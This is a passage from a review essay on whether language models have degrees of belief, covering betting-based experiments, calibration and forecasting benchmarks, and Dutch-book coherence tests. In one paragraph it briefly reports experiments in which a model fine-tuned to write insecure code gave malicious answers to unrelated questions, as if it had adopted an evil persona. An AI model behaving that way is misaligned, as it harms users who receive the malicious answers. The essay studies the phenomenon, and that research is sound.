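Smolin and Wilder looked at how much such answers vary. They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. For each case, each model wrote five separate passages of reasoning, without being told to settle on a number. It then gave five separate probabilities starting from each passage. On average, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. The proportion would be half if, for example, the average for each passage typically lay 10 percentage points from the overall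 average, and individual answers typically lay 10 points from the average for their own passage.

In a further experiment, the researchers had the models answer all 16 questions after each of 20 passages. Answers usually predicted each other better when they followed the same passage than when they followed different ones, but answers from different passages usually still had some predictive value. The same model therefore tends to start separate conversations with similar degrees of belief, which can diverge as it reasons.

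If we attribute all these credences to the model as a whole, it is open to a Dutch book, as the umbrella company was. A bookmaker could pay one conversation 20p for a ticket that pays £1 if the patient is ill, and sell the same ticket to the other for 40p. Anyone who had to cover both conversations' bets would lose 20p whatever the diagnosis, although each conversation was coherent. We could average the conversations' credences, but neither conversation would act on the average.

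Outright opinions seem to vary less. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradict themselves when researchers repeat a question, but models retrained on a narrow task often do. A leading model could still put a risk at 20% in one conversation and 40% in another, and answer "probably not" in both.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs, and that each is a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his reasons. The model is a poor candidate for what we are talking to, because it is an abstract function that stays the same during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. The computers that run it are also poor candidates, because a single conversation can move between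 servers in New York, Texas and California, and one server can handle many conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin agree with Chalmers that conversations are better candidates than models or computers, but disagree with him about what happens if a company switches to a different model halfway through. Chalmers holds that the same individual continues, because the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind replaces the old one. As a model processes a conversation, it stores numbers that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A different model cannot use these numbers, so it has to process the transcript from the start and compute its own.

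In one experiment, Claude, a model made by Anthropic, continued a poem after a line ending in "grab it". Before it began the next line, its activations contained a representation of the word "rabbit", which it then used as the rhyme. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it might plan a different rhyme. It might also have a different credence about a patient after reading the same notes. Moving the conversation to another server matters much less, since the same model would recompute almost the same activations.

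We could test part of this disagreement by extending Smolin and Wilder's experiment. One model would write the reasoning, and either the same model or a different one would answer the questions. If the answers differed sharply between models, it would be hard to say that a single set of credences had persisted through the switch. If the answers stayed the same, Beckmann and Butlin could still argue that the new model had merely formed similar beliefs.

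The believer might also be a character, or persona, that the model plays. A model can answer as a doctor, a conspiracy theorist or the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to be, and its apparent beliefs change accordingly. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, as if it had adopted an evil character. They therefore add two candidates for the believer: a persona within one conversation, and a persona that the same model adopts across many conversations.

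Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, asks whether a language model is a platform that can simulate many agents or a single agent with its own beliefs underneath. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that the signal in a model's activations for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona, which counts against a separate set of beliefs underneath. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment varied the reasoning and not the persona, so we cannot use it to decide whether a conversation or a character is the better candidate for what has the beliefs.

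### Behaviourist, interpretationist and mentalist conclusions

A behaviourist cannot read a credence directly off Smolin and Wilder's z, because its scale comes from the probabilities that the model states. If every stated probability were too high, z would be too high as well. But the bets also give a range for the credence. A model that declines to risk 1 point to gain 2, but accepts when it could gain 4, acts as if its credence is between 0.2 and 0.33. On the adviser interpretation, this is a credence in the behaviourist's sense, at least when the model makes the same choices on most runs. The evidence covers only a narrow set of yes-or-no decisions.

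Interpretationists can draw a stronger conclusion. *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, discusses a version of interpretationism that judges an interpretation by how well it predicts a system's actions. Smolin and Wilder test this kind of prediction directly, and their best models do well. Goldstein and Lederman also want the believer to be an entity with coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires, and they want to divide the system no more finely than necessary. Conversations fit this better than whole models do, because a model may have different degrees of belief about the same patient in different conversations.

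Freedman and Toni predicted most choices without supposing that the model believed anything. Wilder accepts that a system can be predictable without having beliefs, and argues that to have them, its behaviour must also fit some standard of rationality. The strongest models meet this condition in Smolin and Wilder's tests, since the same degree of belief leads to suitably different decisions when the payoffs change. But the prompts supplied most of the payoffs, so the tests give an interpretationist much better evidence about what the models believe than about what they want.

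For a mentalist, the experiment with passages of reasoning is more informative than the predictions. Only the randomly generated passage changed; the patient and the model stayed the same. The stated probabilities and the decisions tended to change together, so the passage must have helped to cause both. Mentalists expect a credence to have this kind of causal role, but the experiment covered only two models, neither among the strongest.

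The model's stated probabilities and its decisions could still move together because of the words in the text. If a passage includes the remark that a player is almost certainly a werewolf, the model can read the remark and answer accordingly. Some functionalists might count the remark, together with the model's use of it, as a credence. A mentalist who requires an internal representation would want more evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore examines both models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. To test whether the text is the cause, researchers would have to change the model's activations without changing the text, and see whether its stated probabilities and decisions still moved together.

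## Stated confidence and output probabilities in language models

Smolin and Wilder asked language models for decisions as well as probabilities, but most researchers who measure a model's confidence don't ask it for decisions. Keeling and Street distinguish three methods these researchers use. Suppose we use all three to find out how sure one model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- We ask the model how confident it is, and it answers "95%".
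- We ask it 100 times, in separate conversations, who directed the film. It names Fincher 70 times, Quentin Tarantino 20 times and Sofia Coppola 10 times.
- We ask "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and look up the output probability of the token "Yes", which is 0.5.

The results suggest credences of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5. At most one can be right, and none is right if the model has no credences.

### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

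A researcher who writes that a model is 95% confident might be using shorthand for something that isn't psychological. Keeling and Street consider two such readings and reject both. On the first, the researcher is only reporting how likely one token is to follow others. But researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not just about which word comes next. On the second, the number is a useful signal that engineers have extracted from the model, and its source doesn't matter as long as it is calibrated. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence. Some explicitly contrast an honest model with one that merely imitates a calibrated person, which makes sense only if the model has some confidence to be honest about.

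More recent work fits this literal reading. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) are interested in stated confidence mainly for practical purposes, such as deciding when to ask a person for help, but they warn that a stated number may partly reflect how a model follows instructions rather than its "underlying epistemic uncertainty".

Keeling and Street also argue that researchers mean credences in the mentalist's sense. A behaviourist would support a claim about a model's credence with a consistent pattern of choices, whereas these researchers cite reports and counts of answers. They also hope to learn how the model processes information, which a summary of its choices could not reveal. Finally, they compare models to students who give the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty. The comparison assumes that a computer can be in the same kind of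 state as a brain, as functionalists believe.

In 2024, Keeling and Street examined whether language models have credences. They set aside models' statements about themselves, because models are trained to reproduce human language and people often say how sure they are. They looked instead for abilities that credences would explain. For example, a model can move through a simulated space with commands like "move left" and then describe the layout. It might do this by being more or less confident about where things are, or by relying on statistical patterns in language. They concluded that credences were a plausible explanation but not an established one. Smolin and Wilder have since shown that one number can predict many different decisions, a finding that credences could also explain.

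### Asking and counting

Keeling and Street object to asking a model for a number because chance affects the answer. A model that answers "95%" in one conversation may answer "85%" in the next, so no single report reliably matches its credence. The objection is fairly mild, because we can repeat the question. They accept that if most of 100 reports fell between 93% and 97%, it would be plausible to infer a credence of about 0.95. But repetition would not help if the reports were consistently wrong. If developers had trained a model to sound modest, it might report about 75% every time while having a credence of 0.95.

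A different problem with counting answers is that the user can change the result without changing the model, for example by choosing another temperature. To find the probabilities at temperature T, we raise each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. If we treat each director's name as a single token, the expected numbers of answers out of 100 are as follows.

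| Temperature | Fincher | Tarantino | Coppola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 52 | 28 | 20 |

The sampling method also affects how often the model gives each answer. Some programs sample only from the k most likely tokens. If k is 2, Coppola is excluded and Fincher's share rises to 70/90, or 78%. Others sample from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, that set contains only Fincher, so the model names him every time.

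Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches a credence. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film would name him every time, not 70% of the time, because he is her best guess.

Training gives a partial reason to expect a match, because it pushes the output probabilities towards the frequencies of tokens in the training text. But those frequencies reflect what people write, and many people may repeat the same mistake. Later training can also alter the probabilities, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts them.

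### From token probabilities to credences

Reading the output probabilities avoids the randomness of sampling, but these are probabilities of tokens, and a credence is in a proposition. Researchers therefore need a rule for getting from token probabilities to credences, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the first token of its answer to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

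| Token | Output probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" | 0.15 |
| "No", "no" | 0.10 |
| "probably" | 0.20 |
| "triangle", "Basingstoke" and other irrelevant tokens | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence that Fincher directed the film with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.5. Keeling and Street reject the principle because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm that he directed it, and there is no reason to favour one of these words over the others.

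Under the additive principle, the model's credence that Fincher directed the film is the sum of the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, which is 0.65. Its credence that he did not is likewise the sum for the negative tokens, which is 0.1. The two credences should add up to 1 but total only 0.75, because some of the probability goes to tokens that are neither affirmative nor negative.

The normalised principle divides the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals together:

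0.65 / (0.65 + 0.10) = 0.87.

This is reasonable if the remaining tokens are all like "triangle". But "probably" is a sensible answer that expresses a degree of confidence, so Keeling and Street see no good reason to ignore it. It is also unclear how to include it. If we counted "probably" as three quarters of a "yes" and ignored only the irrelevant tokens, the credence would be 0.84. If we counted it as half, the credence would be 0.79. The output probability measures how likely the model is to use the word, and the word itself expresses a degree of confidence, but there is no rule for combining the two.

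Even with a rule that dealt with every token, a model can give different probabilities when the same question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Telling the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" would make the three principles agree more closely, but the choice of wording would still affect the result.

These are good objections to any rule that equates a credence with a number calculated from tokens. But a researcher may need only a number that tends to rise and fall with the credence, and Smolin and Wilder use stated probabilities in this way. Their results weaken Keeling and Street's doubts about asking a model for a number, at least for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder did not test the three bridge principles.

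### How well calibrated models are

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) was among the early papers suggesting that models can state calibrated confidence when suitably prompted. More recent results vary widely between models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, usually state nearly maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. A measure based on output probabilities separates their right answers from their wrong ones much better.

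Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 larger and smaller models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern can arise without a special bias: if stated confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, it will fall by less than accuracy does when the questions get harder.

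For one of the six sets, Michael and colleagues could calculate the true probabilities from official US life tables. They told each model a person's sex and an age the person had reached. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated how likely its guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but their average chance of being right was under 10%. Across all four margins, the five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% chance of being right, while the other six averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% chance.

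ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, 200 unpublished questions with four possible answers each. They scored each stated probability with the squared penalty that de Finetti adopted, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would average 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the random guesser.

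That last comparison is less damning than it sounds, because the score depends on knowledge as well as calibration. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model cannot average worse than 0.25 in the long run, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is good evidence of miscalibration.

The best scores also depend on more than getting the average confidence right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated the same confidence for every question, its best possible score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. It scored lower, at 0.103, so its stated confidence must have helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

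### Forecasting real events

A model might have memorised the answer to a trivia question, but its training text cannot contain the outcomes of future events. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots assign probabilities to such events. Metaculus also enters its own bots. In their prompt, it gives the model news summaries and asks it to describe what would happen if nothing changed, one way the event could happen, and one way it could fail to happen. The model ends its answer with a probability.

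Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to show that they were better. They had won by 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

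The results are similar on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone. But there is little doubt that the best systems now forecast well. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

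### Whose probability is it?

A system can state an accurate probability without having that credence. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a painted sign that reads "30% chance of rain" is perfectly calibrated, but the sign has no beliefs about the weather. A good forecaster also has to give higher probabilities on the days when it rains, which the sign can't do. Even a system that does this may not be stating its own credences, because it can get its numbers from someone else.

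In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report GPT-4.5's results on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. The prompts included the market price. GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model on these questions, but its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

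Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the benchmark's own simple models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Dominus points out that an answer close to the price does not prove copying, since a system could reach a similar number by itself.

Copying does not rule out a credence either. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. That person presumably formed a credence of about 0.36, just as the woman with the umbrella may get her credence in rain from a forecast. Whether a copied number becomes a credence depends on its later effects. If the woman adopts the forecaster's 70%, she will take an umbrella, and she will change her mind if the sky clears. GPT-4.5 may only repeat a number from its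 prompt, in which case nothing else it does need depend on that number.

Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots cannot copy them, although they may find other people's predictions online. The best bots are also more than single language models. According to its developer, the bot that won in the spring of 2026 collects research from several services, uses language models to make forecasts and combines the results of multiple runs. If three runs give 60%, 70% and 90%, and the bot submits the median of 70%, its forecast resembles the umbrella company's official forecast. The 70% may be the bot's credence, if the rest of the bot uses it as one, but it is not the credence of every run.

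Forecasting gives mentalists better evidence than Keeling and Street had. They suggested that models might instead rely on patterns in language. But to forecast new events well without copying, a model has to use those patterns to turn fresh news into a number that is usually higher when the event is more likely. A state that did this would respond to evidence much as a credence does. However, that state might exist only in the reasoning the model writes before its answer, and a tournament score cannot show whether it also guides the model's decisions.

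### Imitating a calibrated speaker

An actor playing a weather forecaster can announce a 70% chance of rain without having a view about the weather. If the script is good enough, the actor's forecasts will be calibrated. A language model might be in the same position, since it learned from text in which people state how confident they are. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that we more easily see models as human-like as they get better at mimicking human language, and that using words such as "believes" to describe them adds to the temptation.

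This objection fits the small models that are nearly always certain, which have apparently learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is warranted. It is weaker against a model that is calibrated on new questions, because the model has no existing answers to copy. To keep imitating a good forecaster, it has to work out which events are likely, and whatever it uses to do so is a candidate for a credence.

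Human confidence is also a poor guide to a model's mistakes. For example, ffrench-Constant asks for the third decimal digit of √867, multiplied by √456 and rounded to the nearest whole number. Most people could not do this in their heads, so a model that copied their confidence would be very unsure of its answer. But nearly all the models were highly accurate on the mathematics questions, and their confidence was well calibrated.

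This evidence has another possible explanation, similar to the suggestion that rats learn to avoid difficult smells. A model might have learned that it does well at arithmetic and badly at recalling particular words from a novel, and state its confidence according to the type of question. Some of the results fit this explanation. One group of questions concerned facts that the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually stated 25% confidence, as if guessing at random, but they were right far more often than that. Their answers must have drawn on information that their stated confidence did not reflect. The "25%" looks more like a standard reply to an impossible question than a report of how likely the model's answer was to be right.

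de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks that forecasting systems are "no longer just roleplaying" and can now reason through a question like a skilled human forecaster. He works with a company that makes such systems, and had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. Their improvement is good evidence that they have more than a manner of speaking. But a system can reason well while playing a role, and the number it announces may be the one that suits the role. An actor who happened to know meteorology could still read 70% from the script while privately expecting a dry day.

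### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a more radical objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If they are right, a model that outputs "There is a 70% chance of rain" has made no claim about rain.

Their first premise is that a speaker's words get their meaning partly from the speaker's intentions. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Unambiguous words depend on intentions too, because the same string of letters could mean different things in countless possible languages. The intention need not be conscious, as long as a thought about the animal leads Sita to say the sentence.

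Their second premise is that language models have no such intentions. A model works with numbers that stand for fragments of text, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training teaches the model only which fragments tend to follow which. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in it records that its data are language. They compare a language model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a sentence. We can read the trail as English, and may even learn something from it, but the ant has not told us anything.

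Other philosophers think a model can borrow the meanings of its words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false statement on a website. She can still talk about Peano because she got his name from people who use it to refer to him. Language models also got their words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor.

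The second premise is weaker. The word "bat" gets the same number each time it enters the network, but Keeling and Street explain that each layer then updates a token's representation according to its relations with other tokens. The network can therefore represent "bat" differently after "cave" and after "cricket". This removes one reason for thinking that a model can't mean the animal, though it doesn't prove that it can.

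A number can also be evidence of a credence without meaning anything. Lak's rats weren't communicating when they waited for water, but the length of their wait was a good guide to their confidence. In the same way, the output "70%" might indicate a model's inner state whether or not it means anything in English.

We would still have to show that the state is about rain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if a model has any beliefs, they concern only which tokens go together. Forecasting counts somewhat against this. For example, the answer to a Metaculus question about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 depended on cars, not on words. A system that does well on hundreds of such questions must carry information about the events themselves. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an effect does not always represent its cause. Tree rings carry information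 about past rainfall even though trees have no beliefs about the weather.

### Why behaviourists have little use for reports

A strict behaviourist derives credences from preferences, so a stated probability matters only if the speaker prefers the consequences of stating that number to those of stating another. De Finetti's penalty was meant to ensure this by making an honest announcement the best one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the same penalty to grade models, but a model loses nothing when its score is bad. In the Metaculus tournament of spring 2026, developers competed for $50,000, which gave them, but not the language models, a reason to want accurate forecasts. If a model has no preference between announcing 0.7 and announcing 0.9, a behaviourist can infer nothing about its credence from its announcing 0.7.

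Counts of answers and output probabilities are no more useful to a behaviourist. An agent that wants to be right and has a credence of 0.7 that the answer is "Yes" should answer "Yes" every time. A model that answers "Yes" on 70% of runs looks to the behaviourist like an agent that is indifferent between the two answers or has inconsistent preferences.

A more permissive behaviourist can still use reports to predict choices, which is reasonable for the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. But if a model's reports consistently conflict with its bets, a behaviourist has to infer its credences from the bets.

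## Tests of whether language models' probabilities are coherent

Whether a language model with incoherent probabilities can have credences depends on what a credence is. A behaviourist who identifies credences with betting prices, as de Finetti did, can accept that some credences are incoherent. But a behaviourist who relies on Savage's theorem has to say that an agent whose preferences violate Savage's axioms has no credences.

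For a mentalist, an agent with incoherent credences still has credences, but they are faulty in much the same way as two outright beliefs that contradict each other. Yamin and colleagues add that an agent's decisions can fit its stated beliefs even if those beliefs break the rules of probability. A doctor who treats every patient she thinks has more than a 20% chance of being ill is following her beliefs, even if the probabilities she gives for illness and health add up to 110%.

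### How much incoherence is too much

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, points out that checking a set of logically connected probabilities for coherence is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow as the set grows. He infers that people and machines can be coherent only to a degree. A behaviourist who required perfect coherence would therefore have to conclude that almost nothing has credences. The behaviourist could instead require an agent to be only close enough to coherent, but would then have to decide how close is enough.

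One way to measure incoherence is to find the smallest change in prices that would remove it. For the man who priced a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain at 0.6 each, that change is to lower both prices by 0.1, so any coherent description of him misstates at least one price by 0.1 or more. A theorist might accept errors of up to 0.01 for the sake of a simple description. Dragonevskiy also limits how many claims the bookmaker can combine. On his proposal, an agent is coherent to a given degree if no bookmaker within that limit can guarantee more than a given profit.

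A theorist could also count only the incoherence that changes a decision. With the utilities in the umbrella example, the woman takes her umbrella whenever her credence in rain is above 0.5. If she gives rain 0.72 and dry weather 0.32, her second answer implies 0.68 for rain, and she takes the umbrella either way. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, similarly define "action coherence" for statistical models that choose which data to collect next. In one experiment, two formulas that always select the same data for a coherent model selected different data in 26–80% of decisions, depending on the model. How much a disagreement worsened the results depended on how accurate the model was, not on how incoherent it was.

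These were not language models, but the idea suits a behaviourist, who uses credences only to summarise choices. Its drawback is that the threshold depends on the decision. The woman would have a credence in rain when choosing whether to take an umbrella, but perhaps not when pricing a ticket to the nearest cent.

Mentalist accounts require no such threshold, but they do require a system's probabilities to be somewhat stable. If a system gave a different probability of rain each time the question was reworded, it would be hard to argue that anything inside it represented how likely rain was.

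### Betting against fifteen models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of share prices. They showed each model a company's daily returns over 60 trading days and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. They then asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of two or three ranges, making 14 events in all. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. They repeated this for 100 combinations of company and date.

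They treated each answer as a price at which a bookmaker can buy or sell tickets on the event. They then used a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity within fixed limits, to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In one case, the answers were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for one or the other. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bookmaker keeps 0.0111.

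This profit also equals the answers' distance from coherence. The three answers become coherent if we raise the first two by 0.0111 and lower the last by the same amount, and no smaller adjustment is enough.

GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the fifteen models. Its average guaranteed profit was 0.002, and it reached 0.01 for only 6 of the 100 combinations. A behaviourist who tolerates errors of up to 0.01 could therefore nearly always describe its forecasts with coherent probabilities. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199. A coherent description of its forecasts would typically have to misstate at least one answer by about 20 percentage points, which is too much for the description to be useful.

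The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Neither property guarantees the other. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes incoherence worse. When they added questions about two companies' returns together, such as whether both would fall sharply, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, which was more than the original average profit. Part of that rise is automatic, because extra questions give the bookmaker more bets to combine. The researchers therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were connected. The profit was higher for the more closely connected sets, by about 0.001 for questions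 about two companies and 0.002 for questions about two days.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added remarks from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning" or "My phone battery is at 70%". Most remarks made the forecasts less coherent, and the worst increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One of the two most harmful was the person's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

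A note that only made the model more optimistic about the company would not make its probabilities incoherent. But suppose the note pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. If the model would otherwise have given an event 0.30 and its opposite 0.70, it now gives 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04. The note seems to have changed how the model picks numbers more than its opinion about the shares.

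Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. But when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

The models in this experiment stated forecasts but placed no bets, and the bookmaker existed only in the researchers' calculations. Andrews and Sarkar warn that the answers may not correspond to a model's "true" beliefs. *BASIL* (2025), which tests how models revise probabilities, uses "beliefs" to mean only the estimates that a model states. A strict behaviourist would want evidence from choices, and Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes tests based on theorems about choice and on de Finetti's theorem about prices.

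Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well, so incoherent forecasts would probably lead to some incoherent decisions across separate conversations. But a model given all the bets at once might refuse them, as each of the umbrella company's directors would have.

### Opposites, nested events and rewordings

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about real future events. They wrote ten scenarios for each of three tests: an event and its opposite, a series of nested events, and two descriptions of the same event. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its answers in separate conversations.

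| Test | First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins | 55% |
| Nested events | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% | 80% |
| Same event | At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% |

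Nearly every model gave incoherent answers in more than half of the scenarios of each type when related questions came in separate conversations. When the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave incoherent answers in only 3 of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

The test was severe because the researchers counted any deviation as a failure, however small, and sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7. Each nested series had six thresholds, which made 15 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order was enough to fail. A forecaster with coherent credences who reported them slightly inaccurately would often have failed too. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" some voting restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. These objections do not explain why Gemini assigned a much higher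 probability to 75% of Donbass than to 70%.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations do not share a persistent representation. This fits the view that beliefs belong to the conversation rather than the model. On that view, two conversations can disagree about the election, as two people can, without either being incoherent. But the good results within a conversation are also less impressive than they seem, because a model that has just written "50%" for a Democrat can get the probability of the opposite by subtraction, without consulting any opinion about the election.

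Tests that reword a claim matter most for whether a model's numbers are credences at all, because a credence is in a proposition, however it is worded. A person might give two wordings different probabilities because they fail to notice that "four figures" means at least 1,000. If a model knows this and still gives different numbers, the numbers may be attached to the sentences rather than to the proposition they express.

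Dragonevskiy explains how training could produce such differences. Suppose a model learns from two authors who write equally often. One always affirms a claim and writes formally 80% of the time, while the other always denies it and writes informally 80% of the time. A perfect predictor of the next word gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A bookmaker can buy a bet on the claim at 0.2, sell it at 0.8 and make 0.6 for certain. More data would not remove the difference, because both predictions are correct. A formal text probably comes from the author who affirms the claim.

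The predictor's numbers are incoherent if we read them as credences in the claim, but coherent if we read them as expectations about what each kind of author will write, so a charitable interpreter has a reason to prefer the second reading. This argument applies to models trained only to predict text, but the models in these experiments had further training.

### Unsteady answers and inconsistent ones

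A mentalist wants to know whether incoherent answers come from incoherent credences or from unsteady reports of coherent ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two by asking some questions in three wordings. In one type of problem, the model reads a report and the past record of its source, and has to judge whether the source is careful. Suppose it says that the source has a 60% chance of being careful, and that the claim has an 80% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. Its probability for the claim should then be

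0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the calculated one. The model is unsteady if the gap between them varies around zero as the wording changes, and inconsistent if the gap stays on one side of zero.

Of the seven models, which included some of the newest available, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had average gaps of about 6 points for probabilities near 50%, and their gaps varied greatly with the wording. GLM's gaps varied around values close to zero, and Potash found no clear evidence of inconsistency beyond this variation. Gemini's varied around values further from zero, so averaging its answers would reduce the gaps but not remove them.

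Many of the problems stated every probability in the prompt, so they tested calculation, and all seven models did well on the simpler ones. Problems that instead used phrases like "most sources are careful" are better evidence about a model's own estimates. When these problems also linked several claims, Gemini's average gap was about two and a half times its overall average.

A persistent gap might still come from how researchers read off the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared the language model Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a system that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 problems, each with exactly three possible labels, such as whether a medical study supports "yes", supports "no" or leaves the matter open. For each label, they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was not correct. The two probabilities in each of the 480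 pairs should add up to 1.

| | Average distance of the total from 1 | Average total | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, output probabilities | 0.293 | 0.736 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 1.054 | 10 | 47 |

Qwen's output probabilities were usually too low in total, and its stated probabilities were too high on average. At least one method, and possibly both, must distort whatever credences the model has. Keeling and Street's doubts about deriving credences from token probabilities therefore also apply to findings of incoherence. A researcher who used only one method could easily mistake a measurement error for incoherence in the model's beliefs.

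Li and colleagues also asked Jev the same questions twice. On their own, the random differences between its answers would have produced an average distance of only 0.013, a fifth of the actual figure. This suggests another possible threshold, which would count an agent as coherent enough if its violations are no larger than its random variation. But this standard is most lenient towards the most erratic agents. GPT-OSS-120B, which rarely changes its answers, could fail because of tiny errors that a more erratic model could make and still pass.

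### Changing probabilities in response to evidence

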